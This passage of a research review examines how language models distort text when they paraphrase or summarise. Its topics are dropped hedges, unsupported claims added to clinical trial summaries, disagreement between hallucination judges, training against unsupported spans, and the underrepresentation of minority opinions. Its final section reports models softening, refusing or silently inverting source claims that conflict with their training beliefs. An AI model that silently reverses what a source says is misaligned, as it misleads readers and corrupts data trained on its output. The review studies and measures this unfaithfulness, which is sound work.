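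| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3 | 14.8 | 75.3 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.6 | 15.5 | 69.5 | 49.9 |

The larger Claude models did better at rewriting news, almost entirely because they raised certainty less often. The share of rewrites that lowered certainty stayed at about a quarter. The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty slightly more often than the nano version, but it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. On radiology text, larger models were not consistently better. The Claude and Gemini models also differ in generation as well as size, so their results don't isolate the effect of size. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate of certainty changes in both tasks, but it was also the judge and may have favoured its own writing. Favouritism is probably not the explanation, because the older classifier ranked the three GPT models in the same order.

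The main experiments set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 1, and models sampled from the most probable tokens. With greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), a model always takes the single most probable token. This increased distortion by 9% to 20% across the models, and most of the additional changes made the text more certain. A plausible explanation is that "is" is often slightly more probable than "may be", and in those cases greedy decoding always drops a hedge that sampling would sometimes keep.

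Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for overgeneralisation, where the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, so they recommended the lower setting. Low temperatures also did better in studies of other kinds of loss, including loss in translation chains. Belem and colleagues conclude only that changes in decoding do not consistently reduce distortion, which is enough to rule out temperature as a general remedy.

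Instructions helped more. For the scientific tasks, the researchers first told the model to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate, and then a third that read "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases about equally. Only the third removed the bias toward increases, bringing the ratio of increases to decreases to about 1 or lower. In paraphrases, it cut increases from 26.7% to 19.4% and decreases from 23.9% to 20.7%, so about 40% still contained an error.

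Balance would be of limited use in training text. If one drug's "may work" becomes "works" and another's "works" becomes "may work", the corpus has the right average certainty but contains two wrong claims. A model trained on it could not use one error to correct the other. The researchers suggest feedback on individual rewrites instead, for example from a second model that compares each rewrite with its source and rejects it if the certainty has changed. This is feasible when a developer is preparing a corpus, because the source is still available, but a judge like theirs would often be unreliable on subtle cases.

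### Why accuracy prompts had the opposite effect

These results seem to contradict Peters and Chin-Yee, whose instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion. The wording of the prompts cannot fully explain the difference, because "Do not hallucinate" is about as vague as the earlier accuracy prompt and was part of a set that reduced distortion.

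More importantly, the two studies counted different things. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wuehrl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,600 findings from papers, news stories and tweets, and treated certainty and generality as separate properties. A rewrite can change one without the other. For the invented nap study, "Naps may reduce medication errors" keeps the hedge but omits that the study covered only 84 nurses at a single hospital. "A nap reduced medication errors among 84 nurses at one hospital" includes those limits but drops the "may".

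In the earlier study, a hedged conclusion could still count as too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the models' overgeneralised claims often contained words such as "may" and "suggests". An accuracy prompt could therefore make a model's claims both more cautious and broader, which would look like an improvement in one study and a failure in the other.

The tasks and models also differed. Most of the earlier summaries condensed a whole abstract, so the model had to decide which limits to leave out. A model paraphrasing a single sentence has far fewer such decisions to make, and an instruction to preserve the meaning may be easier to follow. To settle the matter, researchers would have to apply both measures to the same summaries, with and without each prompt.

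### Possible causes

Part of the effect seems to come from the conventions of journalism. When asked to write like a journalist, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often opened with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". One source said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors could make amputation wounds regenerate, and both models reported this as a discovery. GPT-5.4 nano, which had the lowest distortion of the five models on this task, kept "provide evidence". But models also change certainty when asked for a plain paraphrase, which journalistic conventions cannot explain.

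Preference training is another possible cause. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how such a reward model scored different wordings. The average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with a strengthener (a phrase that expresses confidence) and −1.86 for hedged statements. Models trained this way used more strengtheners than hedges, while base models and models with only instruction training did the reverse. Strengtheners were slightly more common in the answers people rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%), so the human ratings did not show a preference for strong language. The paper concludes that people are biased against hedging, and that the reward model matches this bias.

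*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) similarly reports that every reward model it tested favoured responses that expressed high confidence. Both studies concern how models express confidence in their own answers, whereas a paraphrase should express the original writer's confidence. A direct test would run the same rewriting task on a model before and after preference training, which neither study did.

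The third possibility is that models rewrite a claim to match what they learned about it during pretraining. A model has probably encountered many scientific claims there, perhaps in more confident wording, but it has no prior information about a particular patient's lungs. This would fit the lower first-round distortion in radiology text. To test whether agreement with a claim drove the changes, Belem and colleagues prompted models for their stance on the scientific claims and their certainty, then combined the two into a single score. Neither this test nor their other experiments identified the mechanism behind the difference between scientific and medical text.

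## Claims added to clinical trial summaries

Besides dropping words like "may" from claims in the source, model-written summaries sometimes add claims that have no counterpart there. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, looked for these added claims in summaries of clinical trials, where an invented benefit could affect what a doctor prescribes. Williams did not train a model on the summaries, so the evidence covers only the step from source to summary.

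The sources were 200 records of completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. Of these, 146 concerned cancer and the rest mental health or type 2 diabetes. Each record had seven fields, including the number of participants, the primary outcomes and the results. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every record for healthcare providers, patients and payers (the organisations that decide which treatments to cover), producing 600 summaries per model. The models were told to write 150 to 200 words, use no information from outside the record and acknowledge missing data.

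One annotator then scored 51 output pairs, each apparently a record and one of its summaries, on six dimensions: factual accuracy (mainly the numbers), coverage of outcomes, risk and safety, statistical integrity, unsupported claims and selective reporting. A score of 3 meant full faithfulness, 2 a minor issue and 1 a clear violation.

Unsupported claims had the lowest mean score, 1.55, so between 23 and 37 of the 51 pairs received the lowest possible score. Factual accuracy was next at 2.29, so at least 18 pairs had some problem with their numbers. Selective reporting averaged 2.71, which Williams interprets as a tendency to present results favourably. The evidence for that tendency is thin, because at most 15 pairs lost any marks for selective reporting.

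Williams describes summaries that add a drug's mechanism of action when the trial record doesn't mention one. The added claim may be true, but it is an extrinsic hallucination, like "restoring concentration" in the invented nap summary.

The three models had similar scores. Summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims, as Williams expected, because plain language requires more paraphrase and inference. The 150-word minimum may also have contributed, since a sparse record may not contain that much material a patient could use, and a model might fill the gap with what it learned in training.

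The annotator saw only a small sample, fewer than 3% of the summaries, or about 17 per model if the pairs were evenly split. There was also only one annotator, and a second might have distinguished inference from invention differently.

### Automatic scores that miss the additions

Williams also ran all 1,800 summaries through a small entailment model, which estimated how likely each sentence was to follow from the trial record. The average probability was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.251 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the trial records did not support most of what the models wrote.

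The scores correlated modestly with the annotator's overall ratings (0.304) and essentially not at all with the ratings for unsupported claims (−0.058). By my calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about −0.33 to 0.22, so a weak relationship is possible, but it would be too weak to use for picking out the summaries with added claims.

According to Williams, a plausible addition can receive a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. This describes what the classifier did more than what it should do. A mechanism of action that the record doesn't mention does not follow from the record, so its entailment score should be low.

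The classifier may also make the opposite mistake and reject legitimate simplification. Suppose a record gives median survival as 14.2 months with a drug and 11.1 without it. "People who took the drug typically lived about three months longer" is a fair summary for patients, but a small classifier could easily classify it as not following from the record. Williams did not test for this, but such errors would help explain why the averages are so low.

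### Adding background literature to the prompt

As a remedy, Williams tested giving the models ten abstracts along with each trial's record and telling them to use the abstracts only as background. A search program selected the ten from 13,746 abstracts that the registry had linked to its trials. The program ranked abstracts by similarity to the trial's title and summary, with a bonus for those that the PubMed Knowledge Graph database linked to the same drugs or diseases.

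The mean entailment score rose by 0.0125. The share of sentences that the classifier rated more likely than not to follow from the record rose by 0.0130, or about one more sentence in 77. Both results had p-values below 0.0001, but with 1,800 pairs of summaries even a tiny change can be statistically significant. The test also treated the pairs as independent, although nine came from each trial and shared the same ten abstracts.

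A larger problem is that the annotator did not score the new summaries. The only evidence of improvement comes from a measure with no detectable relationship to unsupported claims, so the remedy may not have reduced them. It could even have increased them, because an abstract about a drug is likely to mention a mechanism of action that the record omits.

### A current benchmark and its owner

The best-known leaderboard for hallucinations in summaries comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting them. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Models must summarise each article in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the information in it. Vectara's own commercial detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.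 A refusal to summarise does not count against the model.

When this version of the leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate (3.3%). Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the clinical trial study, had 10.6% in May 2026, according to a copy of the leaderboard on the blog of CodingFleet (2026), a software vendor.

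Vectara measured these rates with its own product and has a commercial interest in the subject. Its announcement ends by offering readers the detector and the corrector, and high rates help to sell both. The rates may still be right, but outsiders cannot rerun the test because the articles are not public.

### Why the rates differ so much

A measured hallucination rate can depend more on the choice of judge than on the choice of model. In August 2025, an older version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high a rate of 0.8%. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports 12.52% for the same model, using a language model as the judge and giving it human-annotated examples. The two tests may not have used the same articles, so the judge may not explain the whole gap.

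*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, although it concerns a dental hygiene coach rather than summaries. Five models judged the same 200 answers from a small Granite model. One judge, also a Granite model, flagged 3.5% as hallucinated, while GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 21.5%. Across the two models GPT-6.1 Sol assessed, other judges confirmed only 68% of its flags, which could mean it was oversensitive or found errors the others missed.

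Detectors are also less reliable on summaries than their widespread use suggests. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), HHEM did well on question answering but averaged only 55.8% accuracy on summaries, where an error is often hidden in a longer passage. Vectara's commercial version may be better, but Vectara's own researchers wrote in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that both trained detectors and language models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations.

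Human labels don't give a consistent hallucination rate. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of news summaries, with 18.4% labelled as hallucinated in the first and 51.9% in the second. In the first, a summary passes only if all three experts give it full marks for consistency, while the second uses a majority vote on each sentence. The first collection has the stricter rule but the lower rate, so the gap probably comes from the summaries themselves or from how the annotators understood their task.

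Two of the researchers then reviewed a sample of disputed cases. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same label but it differed from the original, the reviewers judged the models correct in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have influenced them.

Some hallucination rates are measured per sentence and others per summary. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence summary would have about a 14% chance of at least one hallucination, which is close to several of Vectara's figures. The study also classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, and a single overall rate doesn't show this difference in severity.

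Benchmarks also differ on whether true background counts as an error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, but their scores recovered when the check used outside knowledge. The researchers attribute this to writers deliberately adding context. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, notes that a benchmark's construction and labels determine what counts as a hallucination.

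Williams's annotator looked for any claim that went beyond the record, while HHEM applied a cutoff to a score, and the sources also differed. These results therefore don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is several times less faithful when summarizing clinical trials than when summarizing Vectara's articles.

### Training a model against unsupported text

In most unfaithful summaries, only a few words are wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, therefore trained summarisers on the exact words to avoid. They had four small open models summarise news articles and chat dialogues, then asked GPT-4o to mark each span (a run of consecutive words) that the source did not support.

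The instructions to GPT-4o included two worked examples. In one, an article reports that two aircraft collided, killing all 67 people aboard. It says the jet's pitch changed before impact, but investigators had not determined whether this was an evasive manoeuvre. The summary says that 76 people died and that the jet "made an evasive maneuver". The example marks only these two phrases, and a claim that crews would recover all the wreckage within a day, as unsupported.

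Of the 111,897 labelled summaries, 43% had at least one marked span. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, was unfaithful in 64% to 83% of its summaries, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B was unfaithful in 17% to 30%.

The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the clean summaries alone. Three other methods also used the flawed ones, with a weight ε between 0 and 1 that set how much they counted:

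- **Gradient ascent** reverses the usual loss for the marked tokens. It adds ε Σ log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives to each marked token, so training pushes that probability down.
- **Unlikelihood training** adds −ε Σ log(1 − p) instead. This also lowers p, but the penalty shrinks to zero as p does.
- **Task vector negation** fine-tunes one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on flawed ones. It records how each copy's weights changed, then adds the first change to the original model and subtracts the second, scaled by 1 − ε and ε.

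The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of consistency with the source, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged here over the three datasets.

| Model | Clean summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.02 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.95 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.52 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.63 | 4.67 | 4.75 | 4.74 |

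Unlikelihood training had the highest rating in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Task vector negation was nearly as good on the two larger models, and usually better according to AlignScore, a separate automatic measure. But on the smallest model, its ratings were worse than the baseline on all three datasets.

Unlikelihood training was also the most stable, and it still helped at ε = 0.7. Gradient ascent worked only with a tiny weight (0.01), and larger weights could leave a model unable to write coherent text. A likely reason, judging from the formulas, is that log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so gradient ascent keeps rewarding a lower probability for a token the model has already stopped using. The unlikelihood penalty can barely fall any further at that point.

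The gains are modest. GPT-4o both marked the errors and gave the ratings in the table, so the models may have learned partly to avoid what GPT-4o marks as errors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate its labels, and even the much newer GPT-5 missed many unfaithful sentences in the tests by Ding and colleagues. AlignScore also improved, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is an artefact.

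When one model rewrites text to train another, this method would improve the model that does the rewriting. The experiment did not test what the second model learns from the rewrites. A developer with labelled spans could also use them when training the second model, by leaving the labelled tokens out of the loss. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Goyal and Durrett did this for summarisation models.

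### Additions and omissions as training text

An added claim is easier to find than a missing one if the checker has the source. The checker can look there for support for each claim in the rewrite. To find an omission, the checker has to go through the source and decide which missing details mattered, because every summary leaves out most of its source.

Readers can't detect either fault from the rewrite alone. The phrase "by restoring concentration" reads as naturally as the rest of the nap summary, and a reader who knows some physiology may find it more convincing. A model that knows a field well will probably make additions like this, and a filter for quality or plausibility would let them through. When a model turns web pages into questions and answers, unfaithful answers are just as hard to spot.

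Omissions and additions should also affect a trained model differently, although none of these studies tested this. The model may still learn an omitted fact from another document. But if a summary adds a false or unsupported claim, the model can learn that claim, and other documents would have to contradict it. That is unlikely when the claim is about a mechanism, because researchers rarely list the mechanisms they did not study.

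## Minority opinions in summaries of public deliberation

A language model can reduce thousands of written opinions from a public consultation to one page. An omission matters more here than in a summary of a single article, because the missing part may be all that someone had to say. A summary has minority bias when it represents less common opinions more weakly than common ones. The studies below measured this bias or tried to reduce it in the step from source to summary.

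### Three thousand opinions on ten questions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) surveyed people in the United States on ten questions, with 300 participants for each. Five called for a position on an issue, such as tariffs or accepting more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as "How has AI changed your life?"

Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. Six new participants judged each summary, or 4,500 people in all. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The raters' own opinions were not among those summarised, so a low rating could mean that nobody in the subset shared the rater's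 view.

Testing 18 models against every opinion would have taken far more ratings than people could supply, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to predict the human judgements. On held-out examples, its scores for representation correlated with the human scores at 0.47, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 with five worked examples in its prompt. DeBERTa's correlation fell to 0.20 on two questions outside the original ten.

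The summarising models received an instruction to write an overall summary. The instruction allowed percentages but did not mention minority views, so the results show what models do by default.

### Two ways to find a minority

The researchers first identified minority opinions by asking participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans, and counted only those who answered "yes". They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI. Every model represented the minority less well than the other participants, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1.

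The second method was automatic. A program converted each opinion into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then grouped the opinions, by stance for tariffs and by topic for AI, and looked for isolated ones within each group. The measure of isolation was the local outlier factor:

LOF(x) = average of density(y) / density(x), taken over the 20 nearest neighbours y of opinion x

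A value above 1 means that x has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours do. The most isolated tenth of each group counted as the minority, and the average gap there was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. On tariffs, the overlap was 1.8%, which presumably means 18 of the 1,000 opinions. Two unrelated groups of the same sizes would share about 12 by chance. One person who reported holding a minority opinion wrote only that more data was needed, which is a common view. Another person, whose opinion was an outlier, argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race but did not consider this view unusual.

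Neither method identifies the smaller side of a dispute. The automatic method selects a tenth of the supporters and a tenth of the opponents, regardless of which side is larger, so it finds unusual reasons rather than unpopular positions. If ten people in a hundred oppose a plan for the same reason, most of them may not count as outliers.

### How large the gap is

The researchers extended the automatic test to all ten questions, with 300 opinions on each. Minority opinions scored 0.0364 lower than the rest on average, and the gap for individual models ranged from 0.0310 to 0.0404. For groups chosen at random, the gap was 0.0011. The researchers report that the average minority gap was 34.4 times the random one (33 times if calculated from the rounded figures).

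The comparison with random groups shows that the minority gap is unlikely to be chance, but the ratio is a poor measure of the gap's size. Random groups should have no gap on average, so dividing by theirs can produce almost any large number. The size has to be read on the score's own scale, where 0 to 1 corresponds to raw ratings from −1 to 7 (the range is wider than 1 to 5 because it also had to hold the comparisons between summaries). A gap of 0.0364 is therefore about 0.29 of a rating point.

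The mean gap of 0.29 points is small, although an average can hide complete omissions. If leaving out an opinion lowers its rating by two points, leaving out minority opinions about 15 percentage points more often than others would produce a gap of this size. The gap is about half the difference in overall score between the best of the 18 models (GPT-5 mini, 0.622) and the worst (Qwen3 0.6B, 0.550).

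A more serious doubt is that the judge may give unusual opinions low scores, even when the summary covers them, because its training data contained few texts like them. The random groups can't rule this out, since they contain mostly ordinary opinions. A better check would be to have people with unusual views rate summaries that included their own opinions.

### Leaving a speaker out or misstating a position

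A low representation score could mean that the summary ignored an opinion or got it wrong. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) distinguished between the two. They used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates of 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3) summarised each debate twice, once from the translations and once from the multilingual transcript.

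Using only the summary, another model, Qwen3, extracted everything attributed to a given speaker. The researchers compared this extract with the original speech using BERTScore, which matches words by similarity of meaning. Recall measures how much of the speech appears in the extract, so low recall indicates omission. Precision measures how much of the extract has a match in the speech, so low precision indicates misstatement. If the summary ignored a speaker, recall was 0 and precision was 1, because the summary had attributed nothing false to them.

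Three experts checked 30 extracts and judged 96% of them accurate. The similarity score seems less reliable. In an invented debate about office spending, a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.50, only slightly below the 0.56 for a fair paraphrase. The method therefore probably detects missing speakers better than reversed positions.

**Speaking order** had the largest effect. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 had only a slight bias toward early speakers.

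*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, by contrast, tested two models and found no consistent effect of order, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence of one. The two results may be compatible, because a model that skips the middle of a list of anonymous opinions can still report a view that recurs throughout the list, but could miss a named speaker who appears only once or twice.

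**Language** mattered less. The Claude summaries represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully, even when the models worked from English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations may have lost information. The difference could also come from their measure, which compared English extracts with speeches in the original language and may be less accurate for languages with little training data.

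**Party** affected inclusion more than accuracy. The summaries included more of what left-of-centre groups said (higher recall), most clearly in those written by Claude. The analysis accounted for speaking order but apparently not for language, and party groups differ in the languages their members speak.

### Two remedies for the parliamentary summaries

The researchers first told the models to give all speakers equal attention. This had no significant effect on the speaking-order bias in any of the five models, and it made GPT-5 represent the speeches less accurately overall.

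They then split the task into steps. A model summarised each speech separately under the fixed headings of issue, position, argument and proposal. In the one-level version, it merged these notes directly into a debate summary. In the two-level version, it first summarised the notes under each heading across all speeches, then wrote the debate summary.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that splitting the task reduces the bias by speaking order. Their published coefficients support this for the two-level version, which weakened the bias in all five models, but the one-level version strengthened it in Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Under the two-level version, however, the very first speakers fared slightly worse in the Claude and GPT-5 summaries.

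Neither version removed the differences by language or party. In Phi-4, the advantage for left-of-centre groups became measurable only after the two-step methods restored the missing speakers.

### Combining opinions before writing

A model that summarises opinions directly has to determine the group's overall view while it writes the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, moved this step before the writing. They tested this on reviews of 914 films, with about 94 reviews per film.

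1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked each of seven aspects, such as the plot, the performances and the pacing.
2. A program considers every possible overall verdict. With seven aspects that are each good or bad, there are 2⁷ = 128.
3. It measures how far each verdict is from all the critics together and keeps the closest one. If several tie, it averages them.
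4. A model turns the result for each aspect into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

The distance in the third step is

D(w) = Σ_c Σ_j |w_j − c_j|

where w_j is the verdict on aspect j (1 for good, 0 for bad) and c_j is critic c's score for it.

The table compares this method with a prompt containing all the reviews and an instruction to reflect the full range of opinions. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 for how well they covered important opinions and for how clearly they expressed disagreement.

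| Model | Coverage, direct | Coverage, combined first | Disagreement, direct | Disagreement, combined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |

Only the two Llama models made large gains. For the one film for which the researchers published every summary, both had responded to the direct prompt with programming code or instructions instead of a summary. The method seems mainly to have helped models that could not handle 94 reviews at once. The Qwen models changed little, and GPT-5 got worse at expressing disagreement.

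Aghaebe and colleagues' formula amounts to majority voting on each aspect, although they present the method as an alternative to majority voting. If 90 critics like the plot and 10 dislike it, the verdict "good" has a distance of 10 and "bad" a distance of 90. The formula therefore selects "good", and the ten critics' view is lost before the model starts writing. The disagreement would be preserved only if there were an exact tie.

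This follows from the purpose of the technique. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, belief merging combines several sources into one consistent set of statements. A divided public has no single consistent opinion, though a summary can easily describe the division consistently. The summaries can still sound balanced because they may praise the acting and criticise the plot, which may explain their scores for disagreement.

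A better method for public deliberation would keep the first step and replace the vote with a count. The writing model would then receive "plot: 90 for, 10 against" and could report both sides.

### What fair representation requires

*Minority bias* implies a standard for how much representation a view should get, and researchers have proposed several. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) defines proportional representation as giving each group the same share of the summary as it has of the source. Equal representation gives every group the same amount of text. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) describes both, and a looser version of proportionality modelled on American employment rules, but recommends none over the others.

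Giving each view equal space works when the arguments matter more than how many people hold each view, such as when a planner needs a list of objections to answer. But it can mislead readers about public opinion. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) makes this point about a summary that gives one statement to a popular view and one to its much rarer opposite.

Proportional space, however, may leave no room for a small group in a short text. An earlier paper, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2023), condensed the views of 100 people on abortion policy into five statements, using a rule from voting theory called justified representation. In its simplest form, when k statements represent n people, any group of at least n/k people who share a view is entitled to a statement they support. Here the threshold is 20 people, so a group of ten is not guaranteed a statement.

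The 2025 version lets statements differ in length. A group can claim a statement of length c if it has at least c × n / B members, where n is the total number of people and B is the total length available. If B is five sentences, a group of ten people in a hundred can claim half a sentence.

A third standard would require a summary to mention every distinct view, however rare. A five-sentence summary cannot do this if every unusual reason counts as a distinct view, but there is a case for keeping some rare points. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a Dutch consultation on COVID-19 policy, 64% of the noun phrases in the less common arguments did not appear in the more common ones. Some of that difference would arise between any two small sets of comments, but it suggests that rare arguments can contain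 information that a summary of the common ones would lose. Older systems in the study were also worse at matching rare arguments to the right summary point.

A summary can give a minority view less space without distorting it. If a tenth of residents opposed a plan, "Most residents supported the plan" is faithful even if the rest of the summary is about the supporters, but "Residents supported the plan" implies agreement that did not exist. A summary also distorts a minority view if it makes the view seem much more common than it was, or calls a firm objection a "concern". Stating the numbers resolves much of the conflict between the standards, since a reader who knows that one in ten objected won't judge how common the objection was by the space it gets.

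### One hundred opinions in five sentences

Suppose 100 residents comment on a plan to close a shopping street to cars. Ninety support it, and ten oppose it because some people cannot walk from the nearest car park. The table shows five ways a model could treat the objection in a five-sentence summary.

| Wording | Room for the objection | What the summary conveys |
|---|---|---|
| "Residents supported the closure." | None | Everyone agreed, which is false. |
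| "Most residents supported the closure." | None | Some people did not support it, for unknown reasons. |
| "…though one in ten opposed it." | Half a sentence | The correct share, but no reason. |
| "Ten of the 100 opposed it because some people cannot walk from the nearest car park." | One sentence | The correct share and the reason. |
| "Residents were divided", with equal space for each side | Two and a half sentences | Both reasons, but apparently an even split. |

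The fourth version gives a tenth of the residents a fifth of the text. It breaks strict proportionality but describes the consultation best.

Suppose a developer deletes the 100 comments and trains a model on the first summary alone. A model that had learned the comments perfectly would write an opposing comment about one time in ten. The first summary contains no objections, so training on it doesn't make them more likely. The model may still produce objections from its earlier training, but they would be the usual complaints about car-free streets. They wouldn't include the problem with this car park unless another document mentioned it.

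The second and third summaries mention dissent but leave out the same detail. A model trained on the fifth could learn that the town was evenly split. The fourth gives the correct count, but a model that can repeat "ten of the 100" may not write opposing comments at that rate when asked to speak for residents.

Even a good summary changes how often each opinion appears in the training data. If ten people make the same objection in their own words and the summary states it once, the model trains on one example instead of ten. The objection is then more likely to be removed by filters that favour common text, or to be lost if later models train on this model's output.

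## Summaries of sources the model disagrees with

A language model may leave an opinion out of a summary because few people hold it, and may also soften or reverse a claim because it contradicts what the model learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, gave language models reports of invented studies and asked for one-sentence summaries. The models almost always reported a conclusion correctly if it agreed with their training, but if it did not, they often weakened it, refused to summarise it or reported the opposite. The researchers did not train a model on these summaries, so their evidence covers only the step from source to summary.

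### One document, two claims

Each of the study's 940 document pairs is a template filled in with two claims. The templates average 264 words, and each describes a large study by several institutions and presents the claim as its conclusion. One claim agrees with the model's beliefs, meaning what its training makes it likely to assert without a source, and the other conflicts with them. In one pair, one document gives the integral of x³ as x⁴/4 + C and the other gives it as x⁴ + C. In another pair, one document recommends that infants sleep on their backs and the other recommends that they sleep on their stomachs.

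The main measure is the FaithGap:

FaithGap = F(agreeing) − F(conflicting)

F is the percentage of summaries that are faithful, meaning they report the claim even when it is false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the agreeing documents and 66.7% of the conflicting ones, so its FaithGap is 32.3 percentage points. A model that was generally bad at summarising would do poorly on both versions and have a gap near zero.

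Some pairs are less well matched. In one, the agreeing version says that people of all religions vary widely in behaviour, and the conflicting version says that Muslims are criminal and dangerous. These claims differ in offensiveness as well as truth, so the model's reaction to offensive content may explain part of the gap.

### Eight ways to treat a false claim

The researchers had another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, sort the summaries into eight kinds. The table illustrates these kinds with invented summaries of the false claim about infants.

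| Kind | Summary | Counted as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. [Note: this contradicts medical advice.] | Yes |
| Added hedging | A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
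| Appended correction | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. However, they should sleep on their backs. | No |
| Reframing | This text imitates a research report in order to spread unsafe advice. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | No |

Silent inversion is the most serious of these because the reader ends up believing the opposite of what the source reported and has no reason to check. The FaithGap gives silent inversion the same weight as an appended correction, which lets the reader see both what the source claimed and that the model disagrees.

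This makes the gap a poor guide to how much hidden error a model would add to a training set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on the conflicting safety documents (health misinformation, false science and stereotypes) it refused 46.6% of the time and silently inverted only 1.3%. Developers can easily filter out refusals. GPT-4o had a smaller gap (20.5 points) but silently inverted 14.5% of the same documents.

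### How the gap varies by topic and model size

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of a model at different stages of training), and all of them had a positive gap when asked directly for a summary. The smallest gap, 3.8 points, was for a version of Tulu 3 8B fine-tuned without safety data.

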